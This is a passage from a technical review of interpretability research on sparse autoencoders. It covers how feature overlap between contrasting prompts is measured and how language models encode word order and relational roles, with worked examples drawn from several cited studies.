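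This is an inference about the feature list. The model's activations contain the sentiment of most reviews, since the probe can recover it from them. The regression recorded only whether each feature was present, a limitation Palit and colleagues acknowledge, so the full feature code may contain the sentiment too. Positive and negative reviews could share most of their features but differ in how strongly many of them are active. The reviews also differed in subject and wording, so they were not contrast pairs.

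The features in the graphs can have a large joint effect on the score even when a list of their names gives little information about its value. When Palit and colleagues removed about 200 features that were in the probe's graph but not in the graph for the next token, the average sentiment score fell from 28.3 to −12.1, while the predicted token stayed the same.

### Changing the entity in a fixed template

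*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) compares graphs for prompts that ask the same question about different entities. For example, "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" should be completed with "Austin", and the same prompt about Oakland with "Sacramento". The paper also uses Gemma-2-2B with a cross-layer transcoder. The table gives the mean Jaccard overlap between the feature sets of two entities, for all layers together and for three layer ranges.

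| Question | All layers | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 0.465 | 0.543 | 0.440 | 0.293 |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 0.364 | 0.496 | 0.308 | 0.164 |
| Author of the book with a character | 0.308 | 0.347 | 0.340 | 0.184 |
| First name of a painting's artist | 0.286 | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.212 |

Birardi and Paulo describe these as overlaps between different phrasings. But the number of comparisons equals the number of entity pairs (1,225 for the 50 states), so the entity evidently changes as well. All four overall figures were above chance in a permutation test. To test rephrasing, they wrote five prompts per entity and checked whether each feature behaved consistently. Features were most active on the same word across phrasings in 85 to 98% of cases.

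The Dallas and Oakland graphs share 148 features, while 55 appear only in the Dallas graph and 62 only in the Oakland graph, which gives an overlap of 0.56. The shared features carry about 63% of the total influence in each graph. An early version of the analysis used only this pair, which turned out to be near the 93rd percentile of overlap for pairs of states. Averages over all pairs are 10 to 15 percentage points lower than the figures first reported.

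Overlap falls in the late layers for all four questions, as expected if early features represent the template and the general task while late features represent the particular answer. The paintings are a partial exception because their overlap is slightly higher in the middle layers than in the early ones. Birardi and Paulo could not explain this difference.

Of the 148 features common to the Dallas and Oakland graphs, 15 were labeled "say Austin" in the first and "say Sacramento" in the second. A feature has the same decoder vectors on every prompt, but the procedure names this kind of feature after the word it seems to promote in the prompts at hand. Plausibly, these features promote capitals in general and other features determine which one. If so, a researcher who finds such a feature on both prompts can infer that the model is about to name a capital, but not which one.

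Other features do contain this information. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the labelled features of one state and amplified those of another, trying several strengths and groups of features for each pair. This redirected the model to the intended capital in 72.8% of 2,450 ordered pairs of states. The same intervention on random features, matched for number and layer, worked in 0.7%. But an entity swap is easier than a role swap because it puts a new word in the prompt, and features that respond to that word can distinguish the two prompts.

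### The same content in another form

The opposite design keeps the meaning and changes the form. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, and converting a sentence letter by letter from one to the other changes only the script. Karne compared the sets of active SAE features at the final token in all 62 layers of Gemma-3-27B.

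| Comparison | Mean Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|
| Serbian sentence in Latin and Cyrillic script | 0.73 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Same sentence in Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

The overlap between English sentences and their Russian paraphrases peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and then declined. These pairs share only their content, so the gap between 0.39 and 0.13 is good evidence that many features respond to content.

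The SAEs had roughly 10 to 20 active features per token. If two sentences each activate 15 features, an overlap of 0.63 means that they share 11 or 12, so paraphrasing an English sentence replaces three or four of the 15. If "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" each activated 15 features and shared 14, their overlap would be 14/16, or 0.875. That is higher than the overlap between paraphrases, even though the one feature that differs on each side could be the one that encodes who chases whom.

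The reverse mistake is also possible, because features can become inactive for reasons unrelated to meaning. Karne selected features that had a label describing content and were active on both the English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. Depending on the layer, 7 to 15% of them were inactive on a rewording in English and 21 to 30% on the same sentence in Serbian. Karne notes that a more general feature may replace a missing one.

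Lists of top-ranked features seem to overlap less than full sets of active features. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), the 20 most useful features for classifying text in one language often included only about one to five (6 to 26%) of the top 20 for another. Different tasks and models could account for part of the gap between this and Karne's figures. But the ranking rule also affects which features are selected, even on identical inputs. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared two selection rules and found an overlap of 0.70 between the features they selected, although the overall results were almost the same (a rank correlation of 0.986).

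### Contrasts between different topics

Prompts that have little in common can easily produce very low overlap. Palit and colleagues compared graphs for truthfulness, based on statements such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", with graphs for reasoning, based on questions that require several steps. The mean overlap stayed below 0.07 for every combination of layers. This is little evidence of how the model separates truth from reasoning, because the graphs explain different probes and the datasets differ in many ways besides the concept. Palit and colleagues also describe the overlap between prompts about the same concept as low.

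Template wording affects the measured overlap between abstract and concrete prompts. Exploratory experiments on Gemma 3 270M compared ten abstract terms such as "censorship" with ten concrete ones such as "limestone". The overlap between the two groups was 0.06 when each had its own template, and between 0.17 and 0.24 when they shared templates such as "Tell me about limestone". It was 0.33 in sentences from Wikipedia, measured at the word itself instead of the final token. The two groups remained distinguishable throughout, but the 0.06 figure alone would have greatly exaggerated the difference.

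### The same words with another sense or role

Contrasts that keep the same words but change their interpretation are closer to the problem of cats and dogs. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined words with two senses and counted a feature as blind to the sense if it was active for both and its average activations differed by less than half a standard deviation. With a dictionary of about 32,000 features, 18 to 32% of a word's active features were blind, depending on the layer. With a dictionary four times as large, 22 to 33% were blind. Most active features therefore distinguished the senses, although some may have been responding to the surrounding words.

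The indirect-object task tests role assignment with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) trained a small SAE on 2,000 of these prompts, using activations from the final token at layer 9. The SAE learned features that respond to a particular name much more strongly in one role than in the other, so swapping roles can change the feature code. However, the recipient is also the word the model should produce next, so a feature for "Mary is the recipient" is hard to tell apart from a feature for "the next word is Mary". The training data also contained no other kind of text, and a general-purpose SAE may not have features for this distinction.

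### Low and high anchors

The most complete comparison of two opposite directions concerns model components instead of SAE features. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) studied anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards itself. They asked whether low and high numbers act through the same parts of a model, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

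They turned 100 numerical questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options and put a sentence containing the anchor, about a slot machine, before each one. In one example, the correct answer was 27 days, the low anchor was 15 and the high anchor was 49. The control prompt replaced the anchor with a string of X's that had the same number of tokens. To reduce the influence of option order, they used four orderings of the options in the circuit analysis and twenty in the behavioural one.

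Low anchors lowered the average estimate and high anchors raised it in all four models. The shifts were −11% and +13% of the range of options for the base Qwen model, and about −4% and +4% for the base Llama model. The attribution metric, which was the logit of the correct option minus the logit of the option matching the anchor, fell in every model under both kinds of anchor. For high anchors, its changes tracked the shift in estimates well in the base models (rank correlations of 0.73 and 0.75) but poorly in the instruction-tuned Llama model (0.18).

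Owusu and colleagues then scored the model's nodes, which are attention heads and MLPs, and the edges between them. To test a selection, they kept it at its values from the control run and replaced everything else with values from the anchored run. The selection's faithfulness is the share of the difference in the metric that this recovers. They summarised each method by the area under the curve of faithfulness against the fraction of the model kept, so a method scores higher if a small selection recovers the difference.

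With integrated gradients, edges scored 0.92 to 0.97 and nodes 0.60 to 0.71. Without them, edges scored 0.84 to 0.96 and nodes 0.36 to 0.67. Edges are finer units than nodes, so the method can leave out more of what is irrelevant. Even so, the gap is a reason not to rely on a list of important components, because much of the anchor's effect depends on which connections between them the model uses.

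Owusu and colleagues found that the low-anchor and high-anchor circuits were similar. When they kept the top 5% of edges for each, 66 to 71% of the edges in one circuit were also in the other (a Jaccard overlap of 0.49 to 0.55). Two random selections of 5% would share about 5% of their edges. Attribution was also distributed across layers in almost the same way for both anchors, with correlations above 0.99. It was concentrated in later layers in the Qwen models than in the Llama models.

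Each circuit also worked for the other anchor. Edges chosen with one kind of anchor scored 0.93 to 0.98 when tested on the other, much the same as edges chosen and tested on a single kind. Random edges scored 0.25 to 0.33. (A selection that recovers nothing with half the edges and everything with all of them gets 0.25, so this is effectively the floor.)

Transfer was less even in small circuits. At 5% of edges, the base Qwen model's high-anchor circuit recovered 99% of the low-anchor effect. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, the high-anchor circuit recovered 174% of the low-anchor effect, while the low-anchor circuit recovered only 46% of the high-anchor effect.

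Overlap is a poor substitute for such a test because two circuits can share most of their edges and still differ in the ones that matter. Base and instruction-tuned versions of a model shared 64 to 66% of their top edges, nearly as many as the low and high circuits within one model. Yet when Owusu and colleagues tested the base Qwen model on low anchors using the edges chosen for its instruction-tuned version, recovery at 5% of edges dropped from 92% to 29%.

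### One mechanism with different values

The anchoring results suggest one way that overlap could be high without a representation gap. A model could use the same edges to carry the number from the slot-machine sentence to the answer and raise the logit of the matching option, whether the number is 15 or 49. The estimate would go down for 15 and up for 49 because its direction depends on the value carried. It would be wrong to conclude from the shared edges alone that the model does not distinguish low from high anchors, since its answers move in opposite directions.

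The study's design makes this outcome more likely. The metric compares the correct option with whichever option matches the anchor, so both circuits explain a pull towards the anchor rather than a move up or down. Edges are also ranked by absolute score, so an edge counts as shared even if its effect has opposite signs in the two cases. Some shared edges may be involved in answering multiple-choice questions in general. A comparison with another irrelevant cue that changes the answer, such as a hint naming one of the options, would help separate these edges from those specific to anchoring.

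The explanation applies less directly to SAE features. An edge between two components carries a vector, which can represent 15 on one prompt and 49 on another, whereas a feature contributes a single number along a fixed direction. If two prompts share the same features, the difference between 15 and 49 must therefore come from the features' strengths, the reconstruction error or other tokens. An SAE analysis of anchoring might well find shared features for the task and different features for 15 and 49, much as Birardi and Paulo found shared early features and more specific late ones.

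A feature's activation strength can encode a graded quantity, at least in small artificial models. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* describes a feature whose activation tracks how much more the model attends to the first input than to the second (a correlation of 0.81). Rescaling this feature swapped the order of the output in 78% of the cases where it was active.

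### What a fair comparison needs

To interpret an overlap of 0.8 between two contrasting prompts, we need to know how much overlap to expect between prompts with the same meaning and between unrelated prompts. Both baselines should match the contrast pair in language, length and template. Karne's figure of 0.13 for unrelated sentences, for example, compares English with Russian, so it is probably too low a baseline for two English prompts. Surrounding text also affects overlap, and *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* found that adding context or a new format around a prompt changed the active features more than small local edits did.

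For role assignment, a paraphrase baseline also has to deal with word order. Three comparisons with "cats chase dogs" can do this:

- "dogs chase cats" changes the roles and the word order.
- "cats are chased by dogs" changes the roles and the grammatical voice.
- "dogs are chased by cats" changes the word order and the voice but keeps the roles.

Let $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$ be the amounts by which the overlap in these three cases falls short of 1. If changes in role, order and voice each reduce the overlap by a fixed amount and these amounts simply add up, then the reduction due to roles alone is

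$$\frac{L_1 + L_2 - L_3}{2}.$$

If the losses were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, for example, roles would account for 0.1. Assuming additivity is crude, but the calculation at least keeps us from mistaking a feature that represents the first animal mentioned for one that represents the animal doing the chasing.

All four sentences should end with the same words, such as "The animals running away are the", so that the final token being compared is the same in each. Karne also tried averaging over tokens, but found that only the final token cleanly separated the related pairs from their baselines. Earlier tokens need their own comparison, because the relevant difference may not have reached the final token at the layer under study. For the same reason, results should cover every layer. Karne's peak of 0.57 and mean of 0.39 come from the same set of sentences, and in Birardi and Paulo's product questions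 the overlap is three times as high in early layers as in late ones.

Magnitudes can enter through a weighted version of the Jaccard overlap,

$$J_w = \frac{\sum_i \min(z_i, z_i')}{\sum_i \max(z_i, z_i')},$$

where $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the activations of feature $i$ on the two prompts. For the codes (1.0, 0.6) and (0.6, 1.0) from the previous section, the ordinary overlap is 1 and the weighted overlap is 1.2/2.0, or 0.6. Even this measure ignores how sensitive the output is to each feature, so researchers need the contrastive attribution scores alongside it.

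## How do networks encode order and relation, and what does a sparse autoencoder recover of it?

The expected overlap between two role-swapped prompts also depends on how the network stores the roles. A plain sum of word vectors ignores order, so a network that distinguishes "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats" within a single activation must do more than add them. Researchers have proposed several schemes, and even a perfect SAE would give different results under each.

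### Schemes for keeping the order

The simplest scheme has an unrelated vector for every word in every role, such as one for cats as the chaser and another for cats as the chased. McCoy and colleagues doubt that large language models work this way, because a model would have to learn each combination of word and role independently. The alternatives build the vector for "cats as the chaser" out of parts.

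Tensor product representations, which come from cognitive science, combine a vector for each element (the filler) with a vector for its place in the structure (the role). Leaving the verb aside, "cats chase dogs" becomes the matrix

$$E = v_{\text{cats}}\, r_{\text{chaser}}^{\top} + v_{\text{dogs}}\, r_{\text{chased}}^{\top}.$$

If the vectors for cats and dogs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and so are the vectors for chaser and chased, then the rows of the matrix stand for animals and the columns for roles:

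$$\text{cats chase dogs: } \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{dogs chase cats: } \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $E$ by a vector $u_{\text{chaser}}$ whose dot product with $r_{\text{chaser}}$ is 1 and with $r_{\text{chased}}$ is 0 gives the vector for whoever is chasing, which is $v_{\text{cats}}$ for the first sentence and $v_{\text{dogs}}$ for the second. This operation, called unbinding, is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent. Because an activation is a vector and $E$ is a matrix, McCoy and colleagues assume that the network stores $x = W\,\mathrm{vec}(E) + c$, where $\mathrm{vec}(E)$ lists the entries of $E$ in one column and $W$ and $c$ are fixed.

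Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, survey this scheme and several others. In additive matrix binding, each role has its own matrix, and the network multiplies each word vector by the matrix for its role before adding:

$$x = M_{\text{chaser}}\,v_{\text{cats}} + M_{\text{chased}}\,v_{\text{dogs}}.$$

If the matrices are random rotations, the two versions of the cats vector are nearly perpendicular, so a dot product with each one shows whether cats are present in that role. This increases interference, because the space must hold twice as many directions. Attention layers do something similar, since each head multiplies the information it copies by its own matrices.

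For a fixed set of roles, additive binding and the transformed tensor product have the same form. Once the role vector $r$ is fixed, $W\,\mathrm{vec}(v\,r^{\top})$ is linear in $v$, so it equals $Mv$ for some matrix $M$ that depends only on the role.

A third possibility is relative magnitude. The network adds the plain word vectors but gives one of them more weight:

$$x = \alpha\, v_{\text{cats}} + \beta\, v_{\text{dogs}}, \qquad \alpha > \beta.$$

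Here the animal with the longer vector is the chaser. This is additive binding with matrices that only rescale, so the cats vector points the same way whether cats chase or are chased. This matters for an SAE because each of its features has one fixed direction.

Suppose one activation represents the whole sentence, including a vector for the verb, and an SAE has learned exactly the directions the network uses. The two sentences would then compare as follows.

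| Encoding | Features in the dictionary | Jaccard overlap | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | cats, dogs, chase | 1 | Nothing |
| A direction for each word in each role | cats as chaser, cats as chased, dogs as chaser, dogs as chased, chase | 0.2 | Which features are active |
| Relative magnitude | cats, dogs, chase | 1 | Feature strengths |

Real networks could fall between the last two rows if the role matrices turn the word vectors only slightly. An SAE might then learn one feature for both versions of "cats" and leave the small difference between them in the reconstruction error.

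### Duplicate features and undiscovered relations

Other researchers had already raised composition as a problem for interpretability, but Wattenberg and Viégas appear to have been the first to work through what each scheme would mean for an SAE. They predicted two kinds of failure, which they called feature multiplicity and dark matter. Their arguments, which they described as conjectural, concern idealised networks.

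Feature multiplicity means that several features represent one concept. Suppose activations have the form $x + Ay$, where $x$ and $y$ are independent sparse sums of the same $m$ concept vectors $v_i$ and $A$ is a random matrix. The vectors $v_i$ and $Av_i$ will be nearly perpendicular, so the data look like sparse sums of $2m$ unrelated directions, and an SAE will probably learn all $2m$. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates echo features. A list of three items would produce three copies of each concept, and a tree could produce more.

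Echo features help distinguish the two sentences in a contrast pair, because swapping the roles changes which features are active. But feature labels can hide this difference. If a researcher labels both copies of one concept "cats" and both copies of the other "dogs", the two sentences will seem to share the same features although their codes have almost nothing in common. Matching feature descriptions are therefore weaker evidence of shared features than matching feature numbers.

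Echo features can also differ in their effects. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds information about the previous token to the current one, so that toxic content has one direction for the current word and another for the previous one. A probe trained at a harmless final word would find only the second direction. Subtracting that direction might barely reduce the toxicity of the model's text if the model relies mainly on the first. Attribution handles this case better than labels do because the two directions can have different dot products with the gradient and so get different scores.

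Dark matter is relational information that dictionary learning fails to find. If a network binds two concepts by their outer product, and each can be any of $m$ concepts, there are $m^2$ possible directions, or 100 million for 10,000 concepts. Most pairs will be rare in the training data. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that dictionary learning may find features for "inspiring" and for "architecture" but miss the rarer combination "inspiring architecture".

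Identifiers could produce a different kind of dark matter. Earlier experiments on language models suggested that two tokens belong together when part of their vectors nearly matches, much as two database records can share an ID. The ID's value could be effectively random in each prompt, as long as different pairs get different values. An SAE would then have no recurring direction to learn.

The penalty on activations can also make an SAE merge concepts that the network keeps separate. In the 2024 forum post *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, SAEs for a model with only two hidden dimensions learned features for combinations of synthetic shapes and colours instead of separate features for shape and colour. Combined features incur a smaller penalty. If an activation is the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, two separate features need activations of 1 each,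 for a total of 2. One feature pointing along the sum needs an activation of only $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, and reconstructs the activation equally well. An SAE with spare features can therefore reduce its loss by assigning one to a common combination.

### Order carried by magnitude

Wattenberg and Viégas called for experiments on small models that learn to compose. One such experiment, on recurrent networks, soon gave a clear example of order stored by magnitude. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks of gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them, which requires a GRU to hold the entire sequence in one state vector. Networks of every size solved the task, with accuracies from 95% to 100%.

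Csordás and colleagues first looked for a separate linear subspace for each position. If these subspaces exist, copying one from another run should change only the symbol at that position. When this failed in the smaller networks, they tested whether each position instead had its own scale. To replace one symbol with another, they added the difference between the two symbols' learned vectors, scaled according to the position. The table shows how often each edit produced the intended sequence.

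| Size of the state vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a subspace | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Editing at the position's scale | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

In the two smallest networks, only the magnitude account worked. Csordás and colleagues compare these networks' states to an onion because the symbols lie in layers of different sizes, and any one direction crosses several layers. They traced the layers to the networks' gates, which close gradually over the sequence, so each symbol enters at a different strength. In the largest network, the gates close sharply, and different groups of dimensions freeze at different times.

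*Order by Scale*, a 2025 study, found a related mechanism in a small attention-only transformer. For a copying task, the model has to compress an ordered pair of tokens into one vector and then output them in order. It represents the pair as a weighted sum in which the relative sizes of the weights indicate the order, with no separate feature for order. An attention head can easily produce such a sum because its output is already a weighted average of vectors from earlier tokens. The researchers had expected a direction-based mechanism such as additive matrix binding, and they left the search for relative magnitude in large language models to future work.

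An SAE with one feature per token would activate the same two features for both orders of a token pair, but at different strengths, like the activations of 1.0 and 0.6 in the earlier table.

The 2026 follow-up, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition*, examined what SAEs trained on this model learn. The feature described above, which tracks the model's relative attention to the two tokens, comes from one of these SAEs. It stood out sharply, as 98% of features had correlations below 0.004 in absolute value. Rescaling the feature swapped the two output tokens in 77.8% of the cases where it was active, but only 49.8% of all cases.

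Multiplying an activation of zero leaves it at zero, so every swap must come from a case in which the feature was active. Dividing the two percentages (49.8 by 77.8) therefore gives the share of cases in which it was active, about 64%. In the other 36%, the order must be stored in other features or in the reconstruction error. This result is for a single SAE, and a different training run might split the information differently.

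### An address spread over many features

The most detailed study of a known relational mechanism is *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026), which trained a two-layer attention-only transformer on synthetic facts such as "Alice lives in Paris" and "Bob lives in London" and worked out how the model answers questions about them. *Investigating Relational Composition*, a write-up evidently by a member of the same project, gives the details.

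Each prompt has five to eight facts, each consisting of an entity, a relation, an answer and a comma. The prompt ends with a question that names a relation and an entity, and the model has to return the matching answer. The question puts the relation first so that the model can't succeed just by continuing a pattern it has already seen. The model learned the task with 100% accuracy.

At each comma, one attention head in the first layer writes an address, which identifies the entity and the relation, and the other head writes the answer. The second layer then finds the comma whose address matches the question and copies its answer. Linear probes recovered the full address from the address head and the answer from the answer head, both with 100% accuracy, but could not recover the answer at all from the address head. Large models may use similar matching between queries and keys.

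The address could have been a lookup table with an unrelated vector for each of the 1,000 combinations of entity and relation. Instead it is very nearly a sum,

$$\text{address}(e, r) \approx \mu + u_e + w_r,$$

with a constant, a vector for the entity and a vector for the relation. This formula explains 99.8% of the variance between the average addresses.

Patching confirmed that the model uses the address. When the researcher copied the correct fact's address onto the comma of a wrong fact, the model did not clearly favour either answer. When the researcher also corrupted the correct fact's address, the model gave the wrong answer, and the average logit difference went from 24.5 in favour of the correct answer to 24.5 in favour of the wrong one.

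The researcher then trained SAEs with 1,024 features, about eight of them active per token, on the output of the address head and on the residual stream after the first layer. Both SAEs explained more than 99% of the variance, and the model kept its full accuracy when it used their reconstructions. To see whether individual features matched task variables, the researcher found the best feature for each value and computed its F1 score, which is 1 if the feature is active exactly when the value is present and falls with every miss or false alarm.

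| Variable | Where the SAE was trained | Mean best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Address head | 0.585 |
| Relation | Address head | 0.778 |
| Answer | Residual stream | 0.958 |
| Entity and relation together | Residual stream | 0.195 |

The residual-stream SAE therefore has a nearly perfect feature for each answer but no clean feature for each address. A linear probe still predicts the address from the same activations with 100% accuracy.

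The score of 0.195 is less damaging than it looks, because a dictionary that matched the model's structure exactly would score about as badly. The model builds an address from an entity part and a relation part, so the natural dictionary has a feature for each entity and each relation, and none for the combinations. If the entities in the questions come from the same set of 100 as the answers, there must be ten relations, and a perfect entity feature would be active for ten different addresses. If that feature were used to detect one of those addresses, it would be active whenever the address appeared, but only a tenth of its activations would be correct, which gives an F1 of about 0.18. An SAE with a feature for every address and every answer would need 1,100 features, more than the 1,024 available.

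The scores for the separate parts are better evidence of a problem. Clean entity and relation features at the address head would have scored 1, and two active features per token would have been enough to identify every address. The SAE had about eight active features per token, so it may have split each variable across several of them. Retraining it with two or three per token would test this.

The feature code identifies the address, even though the study's subtitle refers to "What Sparse Autoencoders Miss". The model answers every question correctly from the reconstruction, which is a function of the code, so the code must contain the address in a form that the second layer can use. The code doesn't need a feature for each address, because there are about $3\times10^{19}$ ways to choose eight features out of 1,024. *Investigating Relational Composition* is accordingly more cautious than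 the subtitle, and says that this "is not a full dark-matter result".

Information about a relation is missing from a feature code if no function of the code can predict it, and spread out if some combination of features predicts it but no single feature does. Missing information shows up in the score of the reconstruction error, as in the earlier example of identical codes. When the information is spread out, many features each get a small score. If 100 features contribute equally to a difference of 10 logits, ten of them account for only 1 logit, and other features that merely happen to differ between the prompts could easily outrank them. The scores still add up to the right total, but a researcher who reads only the top of the list will miss the relation.

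### One feature for every word in every role

If a network uses tensor products, it is possible to calculate the SAE features without training an SAE. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, start from $x = W\,\mathrm{vec}(E) + c$ and proceed in three steps:

1. Undo the linear transformation. With $W^{+}$ as an approximate inverse of $W$, the matrix is $\mathrm{vec}(E) \approx W^{+}(x - c)$.
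2. Unbind a role by multiplying $E$ by its vector $u$. This gives the vector of whichever word fills the role.
3. Take the dot product with the vector $v$ of the word of interest.

Every step is linear, so the three combine into a single dot product:

$$s = v^{\top} E\,u \;\approx\; e\cdot(x - c), \qquad e = (W^{+})^{\top}(u \otimes v).$$

Setting negative values of $s$ to zero turns this into an ordinary SAE feature with encoder vector $e$. The feature for "cats as the chaser" will be strongly active when cats are chasing, and weakly active when the chaser is another animal whose vector resembles the one for cats.

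Zhang and McCoy tested the construction on sentences of the form "the linguist will see the student", with 77 occupations and five verbs. They used three language models and three embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector. They fitted the word vectors, role vectors and $W$ to each model's activations, then built an SAE with one feature for each word in each role. Each occupation can be subject or object, so the SAE has $2\times77+5 = 159$ features. The constructed SAEs explained 96% of the variance on average, slightly less than trained SAEs.

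Zhang and McCoy also measured feature quality, the probability that a feature is more active on a sentence containing its word in its role than on a sentence without that combination. The constructed features scored between 95% and nearly 100%. Ordinary TopK SAEs scored 94 to 98% on the language models and 73 to 93% on the embedding models.

However, this measure is a weak test of whether a feature encodes roles. A feature that is active whenever "actor" appears, as subject or object, would score about 99% as a detector of "actor as subject", even though it ignores role. This is because only about one in 77 of the sentences in which the actor isn't the subject has the actor as object. A better test would compare sentences that contain the same two occupations in opposite roles.

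The SAEs' high reconstruction scores may partly reflect variation unrelated to which word fills which role. The tensor product formula explained over 60% of the variance in each language model's activations, while the SAEs built from it explained 98 to 99%. The formula treats each word as either present or absent in a role, whereas SAE features can vary continuously and so can capture this unrelated variation.

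A dictionary of this kind grows much faster than the encoding it describes. The network in this example needs only 82 word vectors, three role vectors, and the transformation that combines them. An SAE needs 159 features because it can't reuse the vector for "linguist" in a second role. In general, the number of features is the number of words times the number of roles they can fill.

The number of combinations in natural language, which Zhang and McCoy call "hopelessly large", depends on how finely the network divides its roles. With 50,000 words and ten grammatical roles, a complete dictionary would need 500,000 features, one for each word in each role. That is far fewer than the 16 million in the SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4. If each of 5,000 verbs had its own two roles, such as chaser and chased, the number would rise to 500 million. Names, phrases and nested clauses would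 add more.

Rare combinations could be a more immediate problem than size. Zhang and McCoy left some combinations of word and role out of the data when fitting their formula, and found that it still worked for those combinations. McCoy and colleagues report the same result for sentences with "scientist" as the subject, after fitting only to sentences where the word had other roles. A model can thus have a predictable direction for a combination that hardly ever occurs. An SAE learns a feature for a combination only if it occurs often enough in the training data, so the SAE may represent common role assignments well and leave unusual ones in the reconstruction error. Constructed features could represent these unusual assignments if the role structure is known in advance.

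### From small networks to language models

The GRU results suggest that large networks may not work like small ones. On the same task, GRUs with a 64-dimensional state used layers of magnitude, while those with a 1,024-dimensional state used separate subspaces. The activations of large language models have thousands of dimensions, but they also have to store much more than nine symbols.

Evidence from language models supports separate directions for subject and object, at least in simple sentences. Zhang and McCoy trained linear probes on the activation at the full stop, and these identified both the subject and the object with high accuracy. If the two roles differed only in magnitude, with the subject's vector stronger than the object's, a probe could find the subject by looking for the strongest word. It could not find the object, because any linear score that ranks the weaker word above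 the stronger one also ranks absent words above both. The two roles must therefore differ at least partly in direction.

A good fit to the tensor product formula would not have settled the question, because the formula includes relative magnitude as a special case in which role vectors differ only in length. The formula also fitted small GRUs and other recurrent networks almost perfectly, even where linear probes failed to recover some positions.

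Language models also use this structure to produce their answers. McCoy and colleagues fitted tensor products to activations from seven open-weight models, including Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-8B. In one intervention, they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the activations for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This is close to a role swap, since only the arrangement of the words changes. Zhang and McCoy's patching experiment was less demanding because it replaced one occupation with another. Patches calculated from the formula had almost exactly the same effects as ordinary activation patches, with correlations above 0.999 in three models.

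Zhang and McCoy fitted their formula to active sentences, in which the subject always comes first, so the role vectors could represent the order of the nouns as well as, or instead of, who is acting on whom. Fitting the formula to active and passive sentences together would help separate the two.

The SAE results are harder to generalize to large language models. The retrieval model's activations at each comma contain little besides the address and the answer, so an SAE can't reconstruct them well without representing both. In a large language model, who is chasing whom may account for a tiny part of an activation that also represents topic, grammar, style and other things. An SAE could omit that part and still have low reconstruction error. The small model is therefore close to a best case, and information that was only spread out in its feature code could be missing from a larger model's.

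Large models can also distribute a relation over several tokens. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) studied DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer, with images of coloured shapes. It measured how much information the activations carry about which colour belongs to which shape, beyond which colours and shapes are present. The single token that summarises the image contained little of this information, but a probe with access to all the tokens for different parts of the image recovered 94% of it. An SAE trained only on the summary token would therefore have recovered little of it, however large its dictionary.

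## Do dictionaries trained on real models contain features for relations?

Dictionaries trained on real language models contain features for some relational information. Researchers have found features that cause a model to give a country's capital instead of its currency, to negate a sentence, or to choose a plural verb. There is much less evidence for features that represent which entity fills which role, and most of it comes from one task in GPT-2.

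The distinction matters because even a perfect feature for chasing would not reveal who chases whom.

### Capitals, currencies and languages

The clearest evidence of features for relations comes from questions about countries. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of features in Gemma 2 2B that work together across layers. They used public SAEs with 16,384 features per layer and took the five most active features at each token. They then linked features in neighbouring layers whose activations had a correlation above 0.9 over the prompt, and dropped any feature active on more than 1% of ordinary text. The rest formed separate clusters. Usually only two or three clusters per prompt had a large effect on the output when the researchers removed them.

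For questions about ten countries, some clusters represented the country and others represented the requested fact. Removing the China cluster from a prompt about China's capital made the model name other capitals, with Madrid the most likely at 39%. Removing the capital cluster cut the probability of "Beijing" from 97% to 6%. The leading candidates then included "China" and "Shanghai", so the model had kept the information about the country but lost the request for its capital.

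Deng and colleagues also swapped relations by removing the cluster for the prompt's relation and amplifying the cluster for a different one. The table shows how often the model then gave the right answer for the new relation.

| Task | Success by new relation |
|---|---|
| Facts about a country | Capital 100%, language 95%, currency 85% |
| Translating a word | Spanish 100%, German 100%, French 95% |
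| Transforming a verb | First letter 81%, capitalised form 31%, synonym 0%, antonym 0%, past tense 0% |

Changing the country and the relation together worked in 90% of cases. For example, a question about China's currency produced "Abuja", the capital of Nigeria. Using only the most influential feature for each relation gave an average success rate of 83% for country facts, compared with 93% for whole clusters.

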